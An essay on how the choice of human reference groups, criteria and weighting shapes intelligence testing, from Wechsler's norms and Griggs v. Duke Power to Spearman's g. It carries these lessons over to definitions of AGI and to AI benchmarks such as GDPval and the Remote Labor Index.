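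Jensen used the term "standardization fallacy" for the belief that a test must be biased against any group missing from its reference group. A thermometer calibrated in Paris still works in Lagos. He was right that a group's absence doesn't prove bias, but by the same reasoning, adding the group doesn't remove bias. Judge Peckham made this second point in *Larry P. v. Riles* when he reasoned that if the items were unsuitable for Black children before 1974, they remained unsuitable, because the publisher had changed few of them. *A Comparison Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (Swerdlik, 1976) reports that 78% of the revised test's items came straight from the old one. If a publisher wants a group's results to affect a test's content, it has to include that group when it tries out the items.

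The date of the reference group matters as well as its members. Flynn gives the example of a performance that earned an IQ of 108 against a sample from 1947 but 100 against a later one, because Americans' scores had risen in between. Swerdlik had 72 school psychologists give the old and new Wechsler scales, within a month, to 164 children whom schools had referred for suspected mental deficiency. Black, white and Latino children all scored lower on the new scale. Swerdlik calculated that if scores were seven points lower across the population, the share of children below a cut-off of 70 would rise from 2.3% to 6.3%, although no child's abilities had changed. In practice, the psychologists didn't follow the scores that closely. Asked about the child they had tested, 86% said they would have made the same decision with only the old test's results.

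### The "well-educated adult"

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a "well-educated adult", but they wrote their own description of this person and did not test any real adults. They count knowledge as general if it is familiar to most well-educated people, or if it "is important enough that most of them have been exposed to it". They don't specify how much schooling makes someone well educated or who decides what is important.

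We therefore can't infer from a score of 57% on their scale what share of people GPT-5 outperforms. We don't even know whether GPT-5 scored above or below the typical well-educated adult, because we don't know what such a person would score, though it would probably be less than 100%. The sample tasks include giving the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, discussing the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many successful lawyers would fail the first task, and many chemists would fail the other two.

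Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not "a superhuman aggregate" of everything such people collectively know. But even if each ability on a list is common, few people may have all of them. Suppose there are ten abilities, and each is found in 90% of well-educated adults. If the abilities were unrelated, only about 35% would have all ten (0.9^10). Mental abilities correlate positively, so the true share would be higher, but the list has far more than ten. A system could therefore be as capable as most well-educated adults and still score well below 100%.

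Giving the tasks to a few hundred graduates would show what human score the 100% mark should be compared with. Until someone does this, the scale is more useful for comparing AI systems with each other than with people.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose testing people on ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. They describe the list as a starting point and expect that some human faculties may turn out not to matter for machines.

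In the protocol's first stage, researchers give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because both people and machines can do unusually well or badly on one kind of question for reasons that have little to do with the faculty. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks. In the third, researchers calculate an overall score on each faculty for the system and for every person, which gives the system's percentile. They should also report how uncertain each estimate is, since a model can give very different answers to the same question.

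Burnell and colleagues illustrate the results with three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the human median on some faculties and would probably struggle with some real work. The second scores above the median on all ten faculties. The third outperforms everyone in the sample on every faculty. Because the single best person's score is hard to estimate reliably, they suggest the 99th percentile as a more practical threshold for the third system. They would still want to scrutinize a system that reached it, since no sample captures everything people can do.

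They say that the second system matches the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If each pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, the figure would be one in eleven. Reaching the median on every faculty is therefore a much higher standard than being as good as the median person overall, and a system could miss it while being more capable overall than most of the sample.

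Nobody could carry out the whole protocol when the paper appeared in March 2026, because several of the faculties had no good tests. Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Adults without secondary schooling

Burnell and colleagues write that it is critical to "sample widely from the human population", yet they exclude adults without an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. They do so because they want to know how systems will perform in real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and hone through formal education. In the blog post announcing the framework, they mention only "a demographically representative sample of adults", not the schooling requirement.

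The reason is fair for historical knowledge or written argument, but weaker for attention, perception and social cognition, which people also develop by raising children or driving a lorry. Adults who left school at twelve deal with real-world situations all day.

The condition excludes more people in some countries than in others, and the framework does not specify where researchers should draw their sample. In the United States about nine adults in ten have finished high school, so the condition would change an American sample only slightly. International education statistics are patchier, but they suggest that a little under half of the world's adults have finished upper secondary school. The condition would therefore exclude more than half of the adults a worldwide sample is supposed to represent, disproportionately those who are older, poorer and from Africa and South Asia.

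Their absence would probably change the results. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points.

Suppose an AI system scores 60 on a set of reasoning tasks. Adults who finished upper secondary school average 60, adults who did not average 45, and the standard deviation is 15 in both groups. The system outperforms 50% of the adults who finished and 84% of those who did not, because it scores one standard deviation above the second group's average. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, which is close to their proportions in the world's population, it outperforms 67%.

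| Reference group | Percentile of a system that scores 60 | Score needed for the 50th percentile | Score needed for the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooled adults | 50th | 60 | 95 |
| Equal mix | 67th | 52.5 | 91 |

The choice of sample doesn't matter for a system that outperforms everybody, and it matters less near the top of the scale than lower down, because most of the highest scorers are schooled adults in either case.

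When test makers leave out people with lower scores, the reference group's average rises and anyone compared with it looks worse. In 1949 this lowered children's IQs, including those of the Black children whom Wechsler's publisher had left out, and some of them went into special classes as a result. In the AI framework, the same effect lowers only the machine's percentile. A farmer in Bihar who never finished school gets no score, and no school or employer will use the results to decide what happens to him. If anything, the condition guards against premature announcements of AGI, because a system has to do better to pass.

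Requiring a secondary education still determines who counts as human in the comparison. A company that announces a system at the "human median" will mean the median of people with a secondary education, and the blog post suggests how easily that qualification can be left out. The requirement does not always make a test harder for the machine to pass. People with less schooling might well do better on a test of the herbal medicine that the Kenyan children knew, or of finding one's way without a map, and leaving them out would make the test easier for the machine. The requirement raises the standard overall only if schooling helps with most of the tasks.

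### Audits of human baselines

Most AI benchmarks have based their human baselines on whichever people were easiest to find. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shows how much this choice can matter. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the 2020 paper that introduced the test, reported that non-specialists hired online scored 34.5%. It estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based mostly on the marks of the top 5% of candidates in the original exams. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was above the non-specialists' score but less than half the estimated expert score.

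*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, by Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025), reviewed 115 human baselines in research on large AI models and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance. It recommends that researchers state which population they want to compare a model with, recruit enough people from it, give people and models the same tasks, score them the same way and report the uncertainty. Intelligence testers had accepted most of this by the 1940s, but Wechsler's all-white sample shows that others may ignore even a clear statement of the population.

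The standard is less precise when fewer people take the test. If ten people average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 15, the average of the population they come from could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70. A system that also scores 60 might then be at the 25th percentile of that population, or at the 75th. With 1,000 people, the uncertainty shrinks to about one point either way. Large samples of specialists are expensive, but a small one may be enough if a system scores far above or far below everyone in it.

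In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Simone Tedeschi, Johan Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two well-known tests of language understanding on which systems had overtaken the human baseline. They found that people and systems had often not answered the same questions. In one part of SuperGLUE, systems answered more than 3,000 yes-or-no questions and people only about 100 of them. Some of the official answers were also wrong. Systems could learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers, including their mistakes, from thousands of training examples, while a person who answered correctly lost a mark whenever the official answer was wrong. The original papers often left out who the human participants were and how much they were paid, so readers could not tell whether the participants had been trying.

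Some of the people who set a human baseline may now be using AI to do the work. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and two colleagues asked online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. A benchmark with a baseline from such workers would partly compare one AI system with another.

Other benchmarks use more deliberately chosen groups of people. ARC-AGI's panels come from the San Francisco public, and GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work, uses experienced professionals. Because these populations differ, "human level" means something different on each benchmark.

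*Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared an OpenAI model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The survey covers subjects such as religion, family and trust. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. The researchers also asked the model which two of three things belonged together. Like Western participants, it tended to pair things of the same kind, whereas the Kpelle farmers paired things that people use together.

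Although a model's values don't measure its ability, and this model is long out of date, the finding matters for ability tests whose right answers depend on who is judging. If the scoring key gives more marks for sorting by category than by use, a model that sorts like an American will look "human-level" compared with any sample, and participants who sort by use will look less capable than the model. Recruiting them would make the sample more representative but would not change the scoring key.

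### Whether people and machines take the same test

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. Few comparisons have managed this.

Unequal test conditions can put the machine at a disadvantage. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled sentences with three levels of nested clauses better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) that the people had first received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When he put a few examples in the prompt, which was still much less preparation than the people had received, a large model did better than they had.

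They can also work against people. A researcher may let a model try a problem many times and count its best answer, while each person has one attempt at the end of a tiring session. The protocol's list of conditions doesn't mention time, which mattered a lot in the argument over the Army Beta. Burnell and colleagues suggest measuring speed separately, partly because a machine's speed depends on its hardware and network connection. This doesn't settle how much time to give people. A tight limit makes the test partly a measure of how fast they work, while having no limit mainly rewards those willing to stay.

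Some differences between how people and machines take a test can't be removed. A person has to see the letters in a text, whereas a language model receives the text directly. Burnell and colleagues regard the model's task as an easier version of reading, so they would expect AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should look for such differences before concluding that either side lacks an ability. Where possible, he says, they should put people under the machine's constraints, or the machine under people's.

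Tools are the most awkward case. Burnell and colleagues think researchers should test the whole system that people will use, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and may not be able to separate them. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the web, for example, history questions no longer test its memory. Burnell and colleagues say that the people it is compared with should at the very least get the same tools. But then the history questions test how well both the people and the system search, and a researcher who wants to compare their memories has to take the tools away from both.

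## Choosing the outcome that shows a test works

A percentile shows how a person or machine did compared with other test-takers, but not whether the result means anything outside the test. To find out, testers choose an outcome they care about, called a criterion, and calculate how closely the scores correlate with it. A correlation of 1 means the scores predict the outcome perfectly, and 0 means they don't help predict it.

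### Teachers, officers and occupations

Terman compared his 1916 test with the judgment of teachers, who had rated their pupils' intelligence on a five-point scale. The correlation was 0.48, which he called "both high enough and low enough to be significant" in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916). He took the agreement as support for the test. After examining the disagreements, he concluded that the teachers were mostly at fault because they had not allowed for the children's ages. This was a reasonable objection, since a ten-year-old who keeps up with a class of eight-year-olds can look average without being average for ten. But a criterion is a weak check on a test if the tester overrules it whenever the two disagree.

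The Army's psychologists compared Alpha scores with officers' ratings of their men and found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. They also grouped recruits by civilian occupation. Engineers scored near the top and labourers near the bottom, which the psychologists took as a sign that the test worked.

Critics call this reasoning circular. Suppose an army promotes only tall men. Height will then predict rank well, and a general could cite the correlation as proof that height makes a good officer. Similarly, if schools reward children who are good at test-like tasks, and employers want the certificates that schools award, then test scores will predict occupation. People can then validate the test by pointing to success under the existing arrangements, and use the test to argue that those arrangements put the right people on top.

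In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in The New Republic that "intelligence is what the tests test". He admitted that this definition was narrow, but considered it "the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests". People often quote it as a joke at the testers' expense, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite it to support the charge of circularity, but Boring was more sympathetic to testing than these uses suggest. His definition avoids circularity because he claimed very little with it. Under that definition, though, a low score is no reason to put a child in a special class until someone shows that the score predicts something else.

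Psychologists have since shown that it does. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues reported on more than 70,000 English children who had taken ability tests at 11 and public examinations at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated at 0.81 with the general factor in the examination results. A critic might expect this, because examinations resemble tests. A study by Lawrence Whalley and Deary is harder to dismiss because it looked at survival, which no teacher or employer decides. It traced Aberdeen children from the 1932 survey of Scotland's eleven-year-olds and found that those who had scored 15 points lower were only 79% as likely to be alive at 76. Existing social arrangements may still explain part of the link, since good examination results lead to safer jobs and better housing.

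A strong correlation between test scores and an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is the right one to use. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that school results, occupation and health make good criteria only because people value them. They don't think researchers should try to avoid such judgments. In their view, researchers should demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, so a test used to decide a child's schooling needs better support than one used only in the laboratory.

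### Scores and job performance

For most of the last quarter-century, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), by Paul Sackett and colleagues, estimated it at 0.31. The estimates differ mainly because the two papers used different corrections for people whom employers never hired.

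An employer can measure the performance only of people who got the job. If the employer hired on the basis of a test, the low scorers are missing, and the correlation between scores and performance will be weaker than it would have been among all applicants. Height barely predicts success among professional basketball players for the same reason. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how much more applicants' scores vary than employees'. To reach their figure, Schmidt and Hunter assumed that employees' scores varied only about two-thirds as much. Sackett and colleagues objected that most of the studies had tested existing employees who had been hired without that test. Their scores would vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so the correction was far too large.

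Suppose the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings is 0.24 among a company's current employees. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and a standard correction for this raises the figure to 0.31. If the researcher also assumes that employees' scores vary two-thirds as much as applicants', the figure rises to 0.44. Both corrections can be legitimate, but much of the final figure depends on an assumption about applicants whom nobody observed at work.

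If scores and performance follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 67% of people with above-average scores will also perform above average. With a correlation of 0.31, the share is 60%, and with a test that has no predictive value, it is 50%. Such a test can be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for judging any one of them. Sackett and others later analysed only studies from this century and got a lower estimate of 0.22.

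The outcome in most of these studies is a supervisor's rating. If supervisors favour people who talk and write as they do, a test that picks out such people will look valid. Defenders reply that the correlation does not depend on supervisors' opinions. Hunter found in 1983 that ability was more closely related to work samples, in which employees do part of the job under observation, than to ratings. This makes it unlikely that prejudice explains the whole correlation, though it does not show how much prejudice contributes to the ratings.

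### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

Before 1965, Duke Power allowed Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to work only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass the Wonderlic (a short test of general intelligence) and a test of mechanical comprehension. They also needed a high school diploma. The company later let existing employees without a diploma transfer out of the labour department if they passed both tests. It set the pass marks near the median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

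The company had never checked whether the tests predicted performance in the jobs. White employees who had joined before the company introduced the requirements, and who met neither of them, were doing those jobs well and being promoted.

In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Duke Power. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act also covered practices that were fair in form but discriminatory in operation. If a requirement excluded Black applicants disproportionately, the employer had to show that it was related to the job. Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

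*Griggs* made criterion validity a legal question and put the burden of proof on the employer, as Judge Peckham later put it on California. It also limited what a general intelligence test could justify by itself. But the ruling did not question the job or the employer's standard of good work. A company whose supervisors consistently underrated Black workers could still have shown a correlation between test scores and ratings, and a court would have needed other evidence to detect the bias in the ratings.

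### When scores affect the outcomes they predict

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, following Anderson, describe how a test can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a school puts low scorers in a class with fewer resources and they learn less as a result, their later results will seem to confirm the test.

Finland provides some of the best evidence for this. In the 1970s it replaced a system that divided children at about eleven, partly by an entrance examination, with a common school up to sixteen. The change reached different regions in different years, so Sari Pekkala Kerr and colleagues could compare young men from the two systems on the ability tests that the Finnish army gives conscripts. In 2013 they reported that average scores had changed little, but that men whose parents had little education scored higher under the new system, which suggests that the old one had held down the scores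 of the children it was least likely to select.

Dividing children by their scores doesn't always harm those in the lower group. Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer ran an experiment in 121 Kenyan primary schools, half of which split their first-grade pupils into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring class. After 18 months, pupils in both kinds of class were ahead of pupils in the other schools. The researchers had assigned teachers to the classes at random, so the lower-scoring class did not systematically get the worse teachers. The harm seems to depend on what schools do for the children they put in the lower group.

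A score might also influence children through their teachers' expectations. In a 1968 study, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. They had picked the names at random. A year later, the chosen first-graders had gained 27 IQ points and their classmates 12, but from third grade up the chosen pupils had no clear advantage. Robert Thorndike objected that the test didn't suit such young children and had given some classes absurdly low starting scores. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments and found an average effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. The effect was larger where teachers had only just met the pupils. Outside experiments, teachers' expectations can last for years and come with real differences in treatment, so these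 studies may understate the effect, but they don't support gains as large as those reported for the first-graders in 1968.

The evidence is weaker for stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson reported in 1995 that Black students at Stanford did worse than white students on difficult verbal questions when the researchers described the test as a measure of ability, but about as well when they did not. The researchers had adjusted the results for the students' earlier SAT scores, which took most of the usual gap between Black and white students out of the comparison. The study therefore doesn't support the claim, often implied in textbooks, that removing the threat removed that gap.

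Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts registered their methods in advance, tested 2,064 Dutch high school students, and found that reminding girls of the stereotype about women and mathematics had no overall effect on their scores. Andrea Stoevenbelt later led several laboratories in repeating a well-known experiment on women and mathematics, and they also found no reliable effect. These studies are less direct evidence about Black students, but stereotype threat is now a poor explanation for large gaps between groups. The argument that scores can be self-fulfilling depends mainly on how institutions use them.

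### Economic value as the definition of AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". IQ researchers use job performance as outside evidence of whether a test is valid, while OpenAI made it the definition of AGI. No one then has to show that a test of reasoning or memory predicts success at work, but the definition depends on what counts as valuable.

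"Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 20 are analysts earning $150,000 each and 80 are carers and cleaners earning $35,000 each. A system that outperforms the analysts and can do nothing else covers 52% of the wages but only 20% of the workers. It qualifies as AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but falls far short if it is measured by jobs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that a definition based on economic value treats other work as less valuable. Counting by wages also values a carer's hour less than an analyst's.

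For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on AGI. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved it, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

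The companies changed the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and that OpenAI's payments to it would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. When Greg Brockman spoke of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that September, no known payment or licence depended on whether he was right.

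The $100 billion test was a poor measure of ability because profits depend on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity as well as on what a system can do. A very capable system might never have qualified if its rivals had given away something similar.

### GDPval

OpenAI has also tried to measure performance at work directly. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total wages. They had GPT-4o classify every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation, and counted the occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. The 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

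People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any necessary files and a finished product. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the work of models and people without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, so this grading is less consistent than checking against a list of right answers, but it is probably closer to how clients and managers judge work.

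The best model in the October 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The judges rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score 60%, not 50%, if judges declared a tie in a fifth of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

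Comparable results for the newest models are hard to find. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI highlighted GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when it announced the model but gave no GDPval score, although GDPval is much closer to the charter's definition. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, publishes ratings based on GDPval tasks, but these compare models with each other rather than with people.

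### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, took their tasks from freelance work. They hired freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, along with the client's brief, the files and the finished work. They added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240 in fields including game development, architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours. Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

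In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a new best of 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

In October 2025, AI came close to matching experts on one measure of paid work and did very badly on another. GDPval tasks come with precise instructions and all the necessary context, and many require producing a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The freelance projects are longer on average, and many require visual design or specialised software. Neither result was wrong, but estimates of how much economically valuable work AI could do depended on who had chosen the work.

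The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of task. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators' overall verdict on earlier AI models. But it passed far too many projects from newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures from a 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which current AI judges do badly.

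In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the everyday work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. Epoch had already handed one task, making basic charts, over to AI and removed it from the test. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard. One small organisation is a narrow sample of the economy, but its staff know exactly what they need from the work.

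### What measures of paid work leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues exclude manual work and work that depends on talking to people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues exclude physical work and projects that require human interaction. Nurses are among the 44 occupations in GDPval, but their tasks are ones that produce a file. A model could match nurses on all of them, and we still wouldn't know whether it could calm a frightened patient or notice that one had stopped eating.

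A benchmark that selects occupations by their share of GDP or wages leaves out unpaid work, because GDP excludes most of it. GDP rises if a woman pays someone to look after her father, but not if she does it herself. Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand economist and former member of parliament, argued in *If Women Counted* (1988) that this convention makes much of women's work invisible to governments. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work every day, and that women do about three-quarters of it.

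Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think GDPval's approach is too broad. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so they test models on chip design, quantitative trading, law and eight other fields, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. This suits an investor who wants to know where AI companies will make money. It ranks work by what AI companies could earn from it, rather than by what people now earn, as GDPval does.

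There are still good reasons to measure paid work. Someone outside the AI industry has already decided that the work was worth paying for, which helps keep researchers from choosing tasks just because they find them interesting. Workers and governments also need some warning of how AI will affect employment. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that businesses can take years or decades to adopt a new technology, so employment figures may not show its effects until long after it is capable of them. Graders can also compare two spreadsheets without knowing who or what produced them, which is harder to do with two afternoons of childcare.

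None of this requires calling the result general intelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he acknowledges that this excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. The charter's wording has no such limit, so a high score on GDPval can't show that a system meets it.

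### How benchmarks steer research

Developers use benchmarks both to measure their models and to decide what to improve. Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to teaching a high school student to the SAT. When developers train models this way, scores rise faster than the ability to do the work, and a correlation between the two that held for earlier models may not hold for the next one.

A popular benchmark can also determine what kinds of models researchers build. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare this with the effect of sorting schoolchildren by test scores. If a type of model does badly on the leading benchmarks, fewer researchers work on it, so it improves more slowly and continues to do badly. They cite the historian Nathan Ensmenger, who argued that chess shaped AI research much as the fruit fly shaped genetics. Chess gave researchers a clear way to compare programs and encouraged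 them to improve how programs search through possible moves.

Benchmarks of computer-based work could have a similar effect. A company that improves its model's spreadsheets can announce a higher score within months, but spending the same money on helping frail people out of bed will not raise its score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. If investors and researchers follow the scores, machines will get better at office work and fall further behind at care, and people may conclude that care was simply the harder problem. Companies also build robots because they expect customers to buy them, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports progress on tests of robotics. Carers could even benefit from their work being left out of benchmarks, since developers would have less reason to try to replace them, but developers would also put less effort into machines that could take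 over the heavy lifting.

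## Combining many scores into one number

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, but the company announced GPT-5.2's result as a single figure, 70.9%. Any such figure depends on how much weight a nurse's report gets compared with a lawyer's brief. Intelligence testers also choose weights when they combine a battery of tests into an IQ. Many would rather derive the weights from the correlations among the tests, by extracting a general factor.

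### How to extract a general factor

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, introduced the method in 1904. A researcher starts with a correlation matrix, which sets out the correlation between each pair of tests in a battery. Here is an invented one for four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Patterns | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
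| Patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Copying | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

The researcher then looks for one hidden quantity that could produce all six correlations. Each test's correlation with this quantity is its loading. If two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for patterns and 0.5 for copying fit the matrix exactly. Vocabulary and arithmetic, for example, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and they do. Real data never fit exactly, so a computer searches for the loadings that fit best.

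Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for copying. The average across the four tests is 43.5%. In people the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute.

The share also depends on the method. Instead of a factor, many researchers calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation in them. It includes some variation specific to each test as well as the variation common to all the tests, so its percentage is higher, at 57% for the matrix above.

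With either method, the researcher can give each person a g score by adding up their test results, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings. Nobody has to decide whether vocabulary matters more than copying, but the choice of tests in the battery affects the loadings.

### How rotation makes g disappear

Gould had used factor analysis in his own research and called its mathematical basis "unassailable". He objected to reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He thought Spearman had found a convenient summary of some correlations and mistaken it for something in the brain.

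Gould (1994) supported this charge with a geometric argument in *Curveball*, his New Yorker review of Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve*. Suppose a battery has two verbal tests and two spatial ones. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.65, but a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at only 0.33. We can draw each test as an arrow, with smaller angles between arrows for tests that correlate more strongly. The verbal arrows then form one cluster and the spatial arrows another.

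Spearman's method puts an axis through the middle of all four arrows. Every test loads 0.7 on this axis, so it looks like general ability. A second axis, at right angles to the first, separates the verbal tests from the spatial ones. Turning both axes by 45 degrees puts one near the verbal tests and the other near the spatial tests. The verbal tests then load 0.78 on their own axis and 0.21 on the other, and the spatial tests do the reverse. Neither axis now has a high loading from every test, but together they reproduce the same correlations and account for the same 65% of the variation as the original pair.

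In the 1930s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone rotated his axes in this way and found several abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, where Spearman had found one. Gould concluded that g "cannot have inherent reality" because it appears in one mathematical description and disappears, or shrinks greatly, in others that explain just as much.

This argument counts equally against Thurstone's abilities, which disappear when someone rotates the axes back. Gould wrote that he supported the theory of multiple intelligences, but if a factor has to survive every rotation to be real, then neither g nor those intelligences are real.

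### Carroll's reply

John Carroll, whose three-level model became part of CHC, thought Gould had ended his account too early. In *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995), he pointed out that Thurstone himself later accepted a general factor.

In Gould's version the axes stay at right angles, which forces the abilities to be uncorrelated. Thurstone wanted simple structure, in which each test has high loadings on a few factors and loadings near zero on the rest. To achieve this in the example, we have to change the angle between the axes so that one runs through the verbal tests and the other through the spatial tests. Each test then loads 0.81 on its own factor and zero on the other. But the two factors now correlate at 0.51, and a researcher can extract a general factor from that correlation, so g reappears one level above them in a hierarchical model.

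| Position of the axes | General factor | Narrower factors |
|---|---|---|
| One through the middle of all the tests | 49% | 16%, contrasting verbal with spatial |
| At right angles, near each pair of tests | None | 32.5% each |
| Through each pair, with g above them | 33% | 16% each |

The percentages are shares of the total variation in the four tests, and each row adds up to 65%. (The last row assumes that both abilities depend equally on g.)

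Gould knew about Thurstone's higher-level g but dismissed it, saying it rarely accounted for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. Carroll called this an egregious error. He had estimated that g typically makes up about half of the variation that a test shares with other tests, as it does in the example. Carroll had reanalysed hundreds of datasets, so his estimate deserves more weight than Gould's.

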